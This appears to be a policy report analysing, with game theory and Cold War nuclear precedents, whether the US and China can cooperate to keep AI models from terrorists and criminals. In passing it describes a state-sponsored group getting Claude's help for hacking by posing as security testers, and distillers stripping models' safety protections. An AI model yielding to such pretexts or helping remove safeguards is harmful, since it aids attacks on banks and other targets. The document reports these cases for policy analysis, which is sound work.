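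Treasury secretary Bessent has the opposite view of what makes talks possible. He told CNBC in May 2026 that the two sides could have "wholesome discussions" only "because we are in the lead", according to Clawdbytes (2026). The lopsided version of the game partly supports this view. China expects to lose 2 if the United States guards and 10 if it does not, so the weaker country has good reason to want talks. But a leading country whose safeguards already work has little to ask for in return. The two governments also made their talks more formal in September, after the gap had narrowed. This is only mild evidence against Bessent's theory, because the presidents had already planned to meet.

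### What the game leaves out

The game assumes that safeguards have the same low cost for both countries. For a company that keeps its model on its own computers, a better filter might well cost 3. For a company whose business depends on publishing weights, the only reliable safeguards may be to remove useful training data or hold the model back, which could cost much more. Suppose safeguards cost China 9. China's total cost would then be 11 if both countries guarded and 10 if neither did, so reassurance from Washington would not change its decision.

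In the game, each country is also a single player, but in reality several competing companies decide. One careless developer, even in a third country such as France, is enough to keep the chance of an attack at 10%. Even if every developer guarded its new models from tomorrow, people would still have their copies of already released models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, so new safeguards could only keep attackers from abilities that Kimi does not already give them.

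Michael O'Hanlon, a Brookings defence specialist who also replied to Chan, finds Chan's proposals sensible but expects them to work only if the major powers stop using advanced technology against each other. He ends by urging China and Taiwan to find a political settlement. Safeguards against terrorists would be a very long way off if they had to wait for that. The game's condition is less demanding, because two hostile countries can still both prefer 5 to 10.

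However, both countries have to fear the attack. If safeguards cost 3, a country prefers that both guard only if it expects a successful attack to cost it more than 37.5. If Beijing expected criminals to aim mainly at American banks and put its own loss at 20, it would rather save the money on safeguards.

### Does Beijing fear the same attackers?

Chinese and American officials and experts have described much the same attackers. In September 2025, two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, issued AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a non-binding guide to nearly thirty risks. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) describe the framework's warnings that terrorists could learn about weapons from AI systems and that open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". The drafters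 proposed removing sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from training data. For open models, they proposed little more than closer study of how security flaws spread between models.

Sheehan and Singer think the framework was mainly for a Chinese audience, partly because the regulator launched it at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations the following week. That makes it better evidence of real concern than a speech to foreigners would be.

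A year later, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) covered hacking in more detail. TC260, the standards committee that wrote it and helped issue the earlier version, warns that attackers can now carry out complex attacks by giving orders in ordinary language. It also recognises that users can remove the safety mechanisms of open models and that developers cannot then repair every copy. An American official could agree with nearly all of this. But the committee still calls AI innovation the first priority, and its list of safety risks includes countries that use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software, by which it clearly means the United States, though it does not name it.

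It is less clear how much these dangers matter to Beijing compared with others. Sheehan and Singer say that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, Lee (2026), who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank focused on competition with China, finds the same priority in a September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen listed six kinds of AI risk, beginning with political security, which included the danger that a convincing fake of a senior leader could cause unrest. Lee also notes that the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Two officials could therefore agree that AI must be safe without having the same dangers in mind, such as viruses or dissidents.

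China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) calls key parts of the Chinese state's idea of safety "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". This is a good reason to keep any dialogue narrow, but a government that worries above all about order still has plenty of reason to fear a terrorist attack on its banks.

China's attention to misuse has also been uneven. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, an official white paper on arms control in late 2025 covered the risk that AI would help people misuse chemicals, but not the risk that it would help them with biological weapons or hacking. Around the same time, a major state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against hacking. These documents fit the description given by a speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, who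 said in May 2026 that AI safety had risen much higher on Beijing's agenda but that the government had not made up its mind about it.

During his visit to Washington in September, President Xi called for the two countries to prevent AI misuse jointly. Chinese experts had been making similar arguments for months, and AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects several from May. Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's at Tsinghua, listed terrorist misuse among the cross-border risks the two countries should assess together. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, cited Mythos as a sign of how fast the risks were growing.

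Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also wanted exchanges on testing and incidents, but warned that China would not accept a framework "defined unilaterally by the US". Geopolitechs describes a more sceptical group that is still mainly concerned with American chip restrictions, content rules and copyright. Some asked why the United States leads the conversation on AI safety when it has no basic federal law on AI.

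Tests and company decisions are better evidence than statements because they take resources. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of human control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Both findings can be true if the models' abilities grew faster than their safeguards.

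In November Concordia AI published an independent safety evaluation that DeepSeek had commissioned. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), DeepSeek agreed the fee in advance and could not revise or veto the findings. This was a notable step for a company that had received a failing grade from the Future of Life Institute four months earlier. The Chinese government has been less willing to make sacrifices for safety. It introduced new export controls on AI in the autumn, but Concordia AI said in its newsletter that it did not expect them to end open-weight releases.

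### Does Washington?

According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, government AI testers in the United States and Britain now treat a major terrorist attack with AI's help as a credible concern. Bessent, who had spoken of keeping advanced models from terrorists, has also warned of large-scale AI attacks on American banks. Democrats have made the same case. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, argues that terrorists could use AI against both countries and that intense competition makes diplomacy essential. Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser and worked to keep America's lead in AI, so he does not see the rivalry as a misunderstanding.

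President Trump has been less consistent. Before the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and he has called efforts to constrain it a "sick conspiracy", as Lee reports. His executive order of June 2026 asked agencies to design a voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days' access to the most powerful models before release. GCSP notes that the order explicitly rejects mandatory licensing. So neither government has yet placed much of a burden on its own developers to prevent misuse.

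Many in Congress see a different threat. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a report that treats China's open-weight models as a danger in themselves. The foreword compares them to the cheap Huawei and ZTE network equipment that American carriers bought and later had to remove at a cost of billions of dollars. The committee's recommendations include building an American alternative and working with allies. On this view, the problem with a Chinese model is its origin, so better safeguards against terrorists would not solve it.

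GCSP claims that major powers now agree on four extreme risks from AI: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that escape control. That seems right as a list of subjects, but the two governments rank the dangers differently. TC260 also counts American-style export controls among the dangers of AI, and the House committee counts Chinese models. The governments probably agree most about attacks on banks and other critical systems, since both have economies to protect and have recently seen models get much better at hacking.

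### Talking without an agreement

Some experts think talks are worth having even if they never lead to an agreement. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought a formal agreement might be almost impossible, but said before the September summit that the two presidents "just need to create political space by acknowledging AI poses risks to both countries" (ABC News, *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*, 2026).

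The assurance game shows why dialogue could be enough. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 30% chance that China will guard its models, and the true figure is 50%. The United States will not guard its own models, because 30% is below the 37.5% it needs. If American officials learn the true figure, they will decide to guard them, even though China has promised nothing.

Each side may well have beliefs that need correcting. American officials who remember the first official AI talks in 2024, when the Chinese team was mainly interested in export controls, could easily think that Beijing doesn't care about extreme risks. Singer's evidence suggests that view is now out of date. Chinese officials often suspect that American talk of safety is a way to hold China back. An essay in September by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, strengthened that suspicion. He called for a slowdown and for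 cooperation with China, but also defended the chip restrictions. China's foreign ministry called it "fearmongering". American officials could weaken the suspicion by showing what they require of their own companies, though they currently have little to show.

Accurate beliefs don't always help, because one side may learn that its fears were justified. If the United States thinks China is 50% likely to guard and then learns that the figure is 20%, it stops guarding. That decision is sensible for the United States on these numbers, but it removes any chance of reaching the better outcome.

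Some arguments for dialogue can make dialogue harder. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, defends talks as a way to see where China is going with AI. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes her asking whether Americans want to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it gives a Chinese official who reads it good reason to say less at the next meeting. According to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, critics in Washington in turn expect Beijing to use talks as cover for complaints about export controls.

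Even so, official talks can show people inside China that Beijing wants to engage on AI, which expert meetings cannot do. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Chan made this point at a Brookings event in October, saying that a "green light from the top" matters even if the talks look limited at first. A Chinese regulator or developer who already worries about misuse has less to fear from discussing it with Americans once Beijing has given that approval.

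## Why might competition defeat cooperation?

The assurance game leaves out the rivalry between the two countries. A country that skips safeguards may release its models sooner and win more users, some of them from its rival. If that advantage is large enough, each country does better by skipping safeguards even when it is certain the other will keep them.

### The prisoner's dilemma

If only one country guards its models, the other gains an advantage, $g$. We assume the careful country loses the same amount. If neither country guards its models, neither gets ahead. The table again lists expected losses, with the American total first.

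| | China guards | China does not guard |
|---|---|---|
| United States guards | 5, 5 | 13 + g, 10 − g |
| United States does not guard | 10 − g, 13 + g | 10, 10 |

If $g$ is 2 and China uses safeguards, the United States still prefers to use them too, because it loses 5 instead of 8. But it would lose 15 instead of 10 if China didn't use them, so it needs more confidence in China than it would if $g$ were zero. If China uses safeguards with probability $p$, the American loss is $5p + (13+g)(1-p)$ with safeguards and $(10-g)p + 10(1-p)$ without them. Safeguards are the better choice when $p$ is above $(3+g)/8$. This threshold is 37.5% when $g$ is zero, 62.5% when $g$ is 2 and 87.5% when $g$ is 4.

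When $g$ is above 5, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by skipping safeguards, however confident it is that the other will keep them, so both end up losing 10 when they could have lost 5.

Promises become less believable as soon as $g$ is above zero. In the original game, a country that planned to skip safeguards gained nothing by lying about it. Now it loses $10-g$ instead of 10 if it persuades its rival to use safeguards, so it has a reason to promise safeguards it won't deliver.

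The countries have a better chance of cooperating if they play the prisoner's dilemma many times. Developers release new models every few months, and a country that catches its rival cheating can drop its own safeguards in the next round. Suppose each country values the next round at a fraction $d$ of the present one, and never guards again once the other has cheated. A country that cheats is then better off by $g-5$ now but worse off by 5 in every later round, so it gains nothing overall if $d$ is at least $1-5/g$. That threshold rises from 0.5 when $g=10$ to 0.9 when $g=50$.

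This works only if each country can tell when the other has cheated and expects later rounds to matter. Many people in Washington doubt that later rounds will matter. In the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, described the prevailing logic as that of a "winner-takes-all race." President Trump said in September that "whoever wins with AI wins." If the winner takes everything, the loser has no later round in which to retaliate.

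### What safeguards cost in the race

Whether $g$ is above 5 depends on what a country has to give up. A general slowdown could easily mean a loss that large, since 5 is only a twentieth of the loss from a successful attack in this game. When Dario Amodei announced in September 2026 that Anthropic would slow its development of AI, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a "significant national security risk", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also slowed his company's work that month. Both acted without a matching promise from China, contrary to what the prisoner's dilemma predicts. But companies can reverse such a slowdown at any time.

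Misuse safeguards usually hold a country back much less than limits on AI development would. A filter that blocks requests for malicious code doesn't stop a company from training its next model, and the company can still give the government and other vetted customers a version with fewer restrictions. So a country can have safeguards on the models sold to the public without weakening its own military or intelligence agencies.

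Testing before release would probably use up more of the American lead. Trump's voluntary scheme gives the government up to 30 days' early access to new models. If it delayed every American release by the full 30 days, that would take up between a seventh and a quarter of a lead of four to seven months. Even then, only customers would have to wait, because the developer could use the new model internally in the meantime.

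For the leading country, $g$ may even be negative. If American filters kept Kimi K3 from learning through distillation how to write exploits, they helped the United States stay ahead.

China's position is harder, because Chinese companies that withheld their model weights would lose one of the main reasons to choose them over better-funded American rivals. Suppose that $g$ is 1 for the United States and 8 for China. China will then skip safeguards whatever the United States does. The United States would have used safeguards if China had, but now does better to skip them too, so a large $g$ in one country is enough to ruin the arrangement.

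In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis used such games to argue that states cooperate more readily when a cheat gains little and its victim loses little. Qi Haotian, in his reply to Chan, makes US-China cooperation conditional on safeguards that cover clearly defined dangers and leave lawful development alone, which would also keep $g$ small. For an open-weight developer, this probably favours removing dangerous virology from the training data over withholding the model, since few customers would miss the virology.

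### Relative gains

This report has so far assumed that each country cares only about its own losses. In the 1980s some scholars of international relations, including Robert Keohane and Robert Axelrod, argued from similar assumptions that states could cooperate without a world government to enforce their agreements. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, replied that they had misunderstood the problem because states also care about relative gains, meaning what they gain compared with a rival. Nobody will protect a state if its rival becomes strong enough to threaten it, so it may refuse a deal that would benefit both sides if the rival would gain more.

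Grieco used a number $k$ to represent how sensitive a country is to the gap between its own payoff and its rival's. A country that loses $L$ while its rival loses $R$ behaves as if it had lost $L + k(L-R)$. If $k$ is 1, the country minds falling a point behind its rival as much as it minds losing a point.

Even modest values of $k$ make cheating much more tempting. With $k=1$, a country facing a careful rival gains by skipping safeguards when $g$ is above two thirds, instead of 5. When $k$ is above 5/3, it gains even if $g$ is zero, because the rival spends 3 on safeguards and it doesn't. Grieco expected $k$ to be higher between long-term adversaries and on matters of security, which suggests it would be higher between the United States and China.

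However, concern about relative gains makes safeguards worse for a country only when the other country has none. If both have them, both lose 5 and neither falls behind. Zheng Lefeng argues that preventing misuse by third parties is not primarily about "relative power balances". That is true once both countries have safeguards, but less true when one of them has to go first.

Concern about relative gains can also discourage the exchange of information, since China would for now gain more from it. This should bother Washington more if China could use the information to compete. China would find it hard to gain an advantage from a list of ways criminals disguise their requests, but easier with a test of hacking ability, because a developer can train a model to do well on it. Officials could avoid most of this problem by discussing how they design tests while keeping the questions secret.

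### When information makes a race more dangerous

The two countries could also learn too much about each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

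Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets $1-e$, where $e$ is its enmity toward the rival. When $e$ is 1, a team considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter $\mu$ measures how much skill matters in deciding the race. When $\mu$ is low, a team can win by cutting corners.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a level of safety equal to its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, $e$, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.6 ahead chooses a safety level of 60%, but one that is 0.1 ahead chooses only 10%. Near parity is thus the most dangerous situation, which counts against the view that it is a good time to exchange information.

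The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| Setting | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, $\mu = 2$ | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, $\mu = 1$ | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The race is safest when teams don't know where they stand, because they then gain little by taking risks. Learning about the rival makes the race more dangerous in the first row and safer in the second, where the teams are less hostile but cutting corners matters more. More competitors make the race more dangerous. With five teams instead of two, the 42% in the first row becomes 67%, which matters because several companies in each country are racing.

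This model assumes that the team with the best score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of the model but adds luck. A state ahead by $x$ in performance wins with probability $1/(1+\exp(-mx))$, where $m$ is the race's decisiveness. When $m$ is 0, both states are equally likely to win, and when it is very large, the better performer is almost certain to win, as in the earlier model.

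Adding luck changes the conclusion about information. In one simulation with high enmity, it was more dangerous for states to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own, but only when $m$ was above about 6. At $m = 6$, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%. At lower values of $m$, where a lead matters less, openness was safer because weak states could see that they were far behind and had little reason to cut corners.

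Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War cases. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles. The United States believed it was behind and hurried to build its own, but by 1961 it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have prevented some of that race. But accurate information can also intensify a race. When the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, the United States saw how close its rival was, so President Eisenhower sped up the American programme. These cases show that the theory is plausible, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them knowing how each race had ended.

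Nobody knows how decisive the AI race is, and the two countries seem to disagree about it. Scott Kennedy of CSIS told the Los Angeles Times that China sees "multiple races", mainly to put AI to use in factories, robots and the rest of the economy. Daniel Remler, who took part in the 2024 talks for the State Department, doubts that China is so uninterested in the most powerful AI and thinks it is simply behind. These views matter because a government that doesn't consider the race decisive may still cut corners if it thinks its rival does. Chinese officials could use talks to explain that they have different goals, but they would have reason to say so even if it weren't true.

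Both models are about learning how capable a rival is, so they give no reason to hide information about criminals or filters. The United States and China already know a lot about each other's released AI models, since American and British testers publish scores for Chinese ones, which anyone can download. Talks on misuse would therefore add little dangerous knowledge unless officials compared their companies' unreleased models.

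Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that if the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too, both states invest less in safety, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. In the simplest version of the model, with enmity at 0.9, safety falls by up to 45% when the two states matter equally. This result seems discouraging for work on misuse, which looks like this kind of danger because a criminal can use the second-best model.

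However, the paper's model averages the two states' levels of safety, so one careful state can provide half the safety by itself. Against attackers who look for the weakest safeguards, safety depends on the less careful state, so each country has a reason to match the other's effort instead of relying on it.

In other models, near parity is not always the worst situation. According to Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a country that is behind won't use a risky technology before it catches up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if it is not very capable. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a pact that could hold without outside enforcement, in which the weaker country gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The United States has so far done nearly the reverse by trying to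 keep advanced technology from China.

### Chips and the fear of a trap

The US government restricts sales of advanced chips to China partly to slow Chinese AI. This gives Chinese officials a reason to question its motives when it proposes safety limits on AI. Jake Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that they see any American proposal for limits "as being a trap".

This suspicion has some basis, because a ban on publishing the weights of any model with strong hacking skills would formally treat both countries alike but hurt Chinese companies much more. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group says that China sees America's "zero sum" mindset as the main problem in the AI competition.

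American officials fear a trap of their own. The Los Angeles Times describes a familiar pattern in which Beijing asks for concessions because it says it is behind. Many in Washington now think China got too good a deal when it joined the World Trade Organization, and again in talks on hacking with the Obama administration. Even at Anthropic, which supports diplomacy, some people worry Beijing could use talks to restrain American companies just as they reach their most important achievement.

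Both fears are mostly about limits on building AI. A country can explain how it tests models or report an incident without stopping any work, so such talks seem unlikely to delay anyone by much. Narrow deals on particular risks would also leave less room for traps than one sweeping agreement, and people in the industry have advised the Trump administration to seek them.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University makes a similar point about the American proposal for a system through which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents. He told Lim and Kok that the countries would not have to trust each other first, only accept that they have shared vulnerabilities. He is right about setting up the system, but using it might take more trust, because a government that reports an embarrassing failure has to believe that its rival won't exploit the news. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance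 in Singapore, also thinks the two countries could easily set up the system but doubts that they will use it effectively.

### Distillation

The dispute over distillation involves several of the companies whose safeguards matter most. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief science adviser, accused foreign groups based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to extract abilities from American models, as O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*. Anthropic had already accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*.

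In September three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, went further. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, and says they acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". It also says Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

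China rejected the accusations as groundless both times. The agencies were careless with their dates. They say that DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and other models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. This error casts more doubt on some of the details than on the main accusation, which OpenAI and Anthropic had each made months earlier.

American officials also present distillation as a cause of misuse. Kratsios wrote that the copiers deliberately strip out the original model's security protections. But he said they cannot reproduce its full abilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). A weaker copy without safeguards can still be more useful to a criminal than a stronger model that refuses to help.

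The dispute makes some of the most useful exchanges harder. Chan proposes that the two countries share the prompts and patterns of behaviour that reveal malicious users. American companies look for similar patterns, such as new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, to catch distillers. Telling Chinese developers how they spot suspicious accounts could also help those developers avoid detection.

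The agencies also advise American companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, to make the copies worse. That may protect the companies, but a Chinese laboratory testing an American model for dangerous abilities could not be sure it was seeing the model's normal behaviour.

Congress may add a legal obstacle to cooperation. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously backed a bill that would create a public list of the companies responsible and allow sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Sanctions on Moonshot, for example, could make it harder for American experts to help the company improve its safeguards.

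Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor in May that talks with China would probably involve "intellectual property theft". Others in Congress were more open to talks, including Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, and James Lankford, a Republican. Blumenthal's fear is reasonable if officials discuss how models work, but much less so if they discuss how criminals use them.

The dispute has not stopped the talks so far. Kratsios made his accusation three weeks before Trump and Xi discussed an AI dialogue in Beijing. The security agencies made theirs on 8 September, 12 days before Treasury secretary Bessent said the two countries had established the dialogue. It is harder to know how much the dispute has reduced what the two sides tell each other.

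### Talking in order to learn about the rival

Chow reports that former American officials such as Jeannette Chu want talks partly to learn about Chinese AI, including what has worked or failed. But as the racing models show, if the United States learns that China is closer than it thought, it may cut corners to stay ahead, and China could react the same way. A September 2026 column in Jewish World Review proposes a safer aim, that each side learn what the other fears about AI and what it is doing about those fears. That would help each government judge whether the other will guard its models, without revealing how close the race is.

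### Hackers who work for governments

Talks about non-state actors are easier if governments can tell which attackers are non-state, but often they can't. In 2025, according to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to automate most of the work of attacking about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. The hackers got Claude's help by pretending to work for a security company testing its clients' defences.

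China's foreign ministry said that it was not familiar with the report and that China opposes hacking. Anthropic said it was highly confident that the group worked for the Chinese state, but it published few technical details that outsiders could use to check this claim.

If Anthropic was right that the attackers worked for the Chinese government, American officials would have had good reason not to warn Beijing about this attack. Beijing would probably have denied any involvement, and the hackers might have learned from the warning how Anthropic had caught them.

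The same people can also hack for the state and for themselves. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese security company, with hacking both on the orders of China's security agencies and on their own initiative. China's Ministry of State Security, for its part, accused the American NSA in October 2025 of hacking the centre that keeps China's official time.

Qi sees an even wider overlap because AI models, cloud services and skilled people move between countries and between public and private work. He therefore thinks that commitments by governments alone won't be enough. He suggests learning from public health, where governments, laboratories and companies already warn each other of outbreaks.

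However, the difficulty of telling attackers apart is also a reason to stay in contact. Chan points out that a group could attack one country and make the attack seem to come from the other. If a big American bank collapsed and the evidence pointed to Chinese military hackers, the two governments would urgently need to talk. A Chinese denial alone would not be very convincing, but server records that led to a criminal gang might be.

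The two governments probably agree more about the danger of hacking than about any other, but it is also the subject on which they have the most to hide. They could discuss biological attacks by terrorists with less embarrassment, because neither government is known to hire freelancers for such attacks. But Singer would share fewer test results in biology than in any other field.

### Does cooperation need a shared purpose?

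Michael O'Hanlon thinks Chan's proposals can work only if the major powers act "with shared purpose". Part of his reason is that AI and biology are harder to control than nuclear weapons, because computers and biological laboratories don't stand out to inspectors the way large nuclear facilities do. He still sees promise in some measures, such as screening people who want to use advanced tools for making DNA and relying on scientists to notice what their colleagues are doing.

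O'Hanlon is probably right about cooperation that requires one country to expose its own people. A Chinese official who tells the Americans about a suspicious biologist in Wuhan must trust them to use the information against the biologist and not China. During a dispute over chips or Taiwan, few officials would take that risk.

Parallel safeguards need much less. A Chinese developer that filters virus-making instructions out of its training data only has to share Washington's wish to avoid an epidemic. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that competition makes it very difficult for the two countries to take "aggressive action together", but a safeguard with a small $g$ is hardly aggressive. The Cold War is a harder test of O'Hanlon's condition, because the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to reduce some nuclear dangers while aiming thousands of warheads at each other.

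## What did US-Soviet cooperation on nuclear dangers achieve?

The United States and the Soviet Union used nuclear diplomacy for four purposes that people now propose for AI talks. They kept the weapons from other countries, warned each other of accidents and agreed on rules for encounters between their navies. The United States also told the Soviet Union about a way to prevent unauthorised use of a warhead. These examples are evidence of what bitter rivals can achieve, but they are some of the better-known successes of Cold War diplomacy, so they don't show how often such efforts succeed.

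### Keeping the bomb from other countries

In 1964 China became the fifth country to test a nuclear weapon, and many governments expected many more to follow. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 promised not to give one to anyone or help others make one. All other members promised not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and to let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that their nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. In return, they could share in civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. More than 30 countries have explored building nuclear weapons, but only nine have them now.

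Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty relied on both willing compliance and superpower coercion. Scholars used to explain the treaty either as a grand bargain, which most countries joined willingly because they preferred having no bomb to living among many countries that had one, or as a cartel, in which the two superpowers forced everyone else to go without the bomb. In Coe and Vaynman's account, a few countries want the bomb whatever their neighbours do, so somebody has to coerce them. The superpowers could do this only because most countries complied without coercion.

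Coe and Vaynman call the superpowers' cooperation to limit the spread of nuclear weapons "collusion". Each had seen an ally become harder to manage after getting the bomb, the United States with France and the Soviet Union with China. But neither wanted to enforce the limits alone, because it would have carried the whole burden and its rival could have exploited the quarrels that followed. For example, Moscow could have befriended a country that Washington had just punished.

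Coe and Vaynman tested this by collecting data on how the superpowers reacted when countries failed to join the treaty or comply with it. The reactions fitted their theory, and they conclude that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons. Earlier studies had doubted that they did. The reactions are better evidence that the superpowers enforced the treaty than of how many countries would otherwise have built a bomb.

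The historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes Coe and Vaynman's account of Soviet motives. In Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), a collection of reviews of this research, he argues that the Soviet leadership worried mainly about West Germany, not China, and wanted to stabilise Europe. The disagreement matters for AI because, if Coe and Vaynman are right, governments collude after their own side's weapons have caused them trouble. The AI equivalent might be a serious attack on China by criminals using a Chinese model, and nothing on that scale has happened yet.

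India's first nuclear test, in May 1974, exposed a gap in these arrangements. India had not joined the treaty, and the plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporters faced a problem much like safety arbitrage, because a supplier that insisted on inspections could lose the sale to one that did not. Seven suppliers, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975 to agree on common export conditions.

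The suppliers' group published its rules in 1978. Members would sell the items on a shared list only to buyers that accepted international inspections and promised not to use them for any nuclear explosion. They would also show restraint in selling plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium, the two routes to a bomb. In the prisoner's dilemma, common rules reduce $g$, the advantage from skipping safeguards, because a careful supplier no longer loses business to a careless one.

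Pakistan still built nuclear weapons. France backed out of selling it a plutonium plant in 1978, but the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan had already taken designs for uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands, and Pakistan bought many of the parts from private companies in Europe. Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Rules for governments were much less effective against a network of individuals and small companies, and AI misuse mostly involves people like these.

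Rivalry also weakened enforcement. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, Washington needed Pakistan's help. Hal Brands recounts in the same collection of reviews that Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, said the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being". A government could just as easily overlook weak safeguards at a company it needed for the AI race.

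### A Soviet warning about South Africa

In the summer of 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari desert. In early August the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter asking for "energetic efforts" to prevent a new nuclear power from emerging, according to the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa's Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023). Moscow sent similar warnings to Britain, France and West Germany.

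The warning seems to have been news to the White House. Warren Christopher, then acting secretary of state, told Carter in a memo of 8 August 1977, *South African Nuclear Development*, that the United States had no evidence of a test site in the Kalahari or anywhere else. History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR* suggests that the Americans already had similar satellite pictures and had kept them from Britain. The memo is better evidence of what senior officials knew, though the Americans may have had pictures that nobody had studied closely.

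American officials could check Brezhnev's claim themselves. A draft reply, Christopher's *Response to Soviet Message on South Africa* (1977), included a request to Moscow for the site's coordinates, size and layout. Within days American reconnaissance had found a testing tower and other structures suited to a nuclear test, according to NZPA's *S.A. action eases East-West strain*, a news agency's version of a New York Times report from that month.

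Washington then organised the pressure. In a letter to a French minister, the State Department (1977) described the United States and France as the two most important suppliers of nuclear equipment and materials to South Africa, with an "urgent and grave responsibility" to prevent an explosion. Britain and West Germany joined in. The State Department's *South African Nuclear Issue* (1977), a cable to the embassy in Tokyo, lists the three assurances that Washington wanted from South Africa:

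- It did not have nuclear explosives and did not intend to develop them, for peaceful purposes or any other.
- The Kalahari facility was not a test site.
- No nuclear explosive test of any kind would take place in South Africa.

South Africa gave assurances, and no test took place. American officials discussed demanding that South Africa dismantle the site, but Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, thought that was "too much to ask". Carter mainly wanted to prevent a test, and he wrote that if the South Africans had to lie about their earlier plans, the United States should "let them save face" (Pierce, 2023, *Turns Out We Came Closer Than We Knew*).

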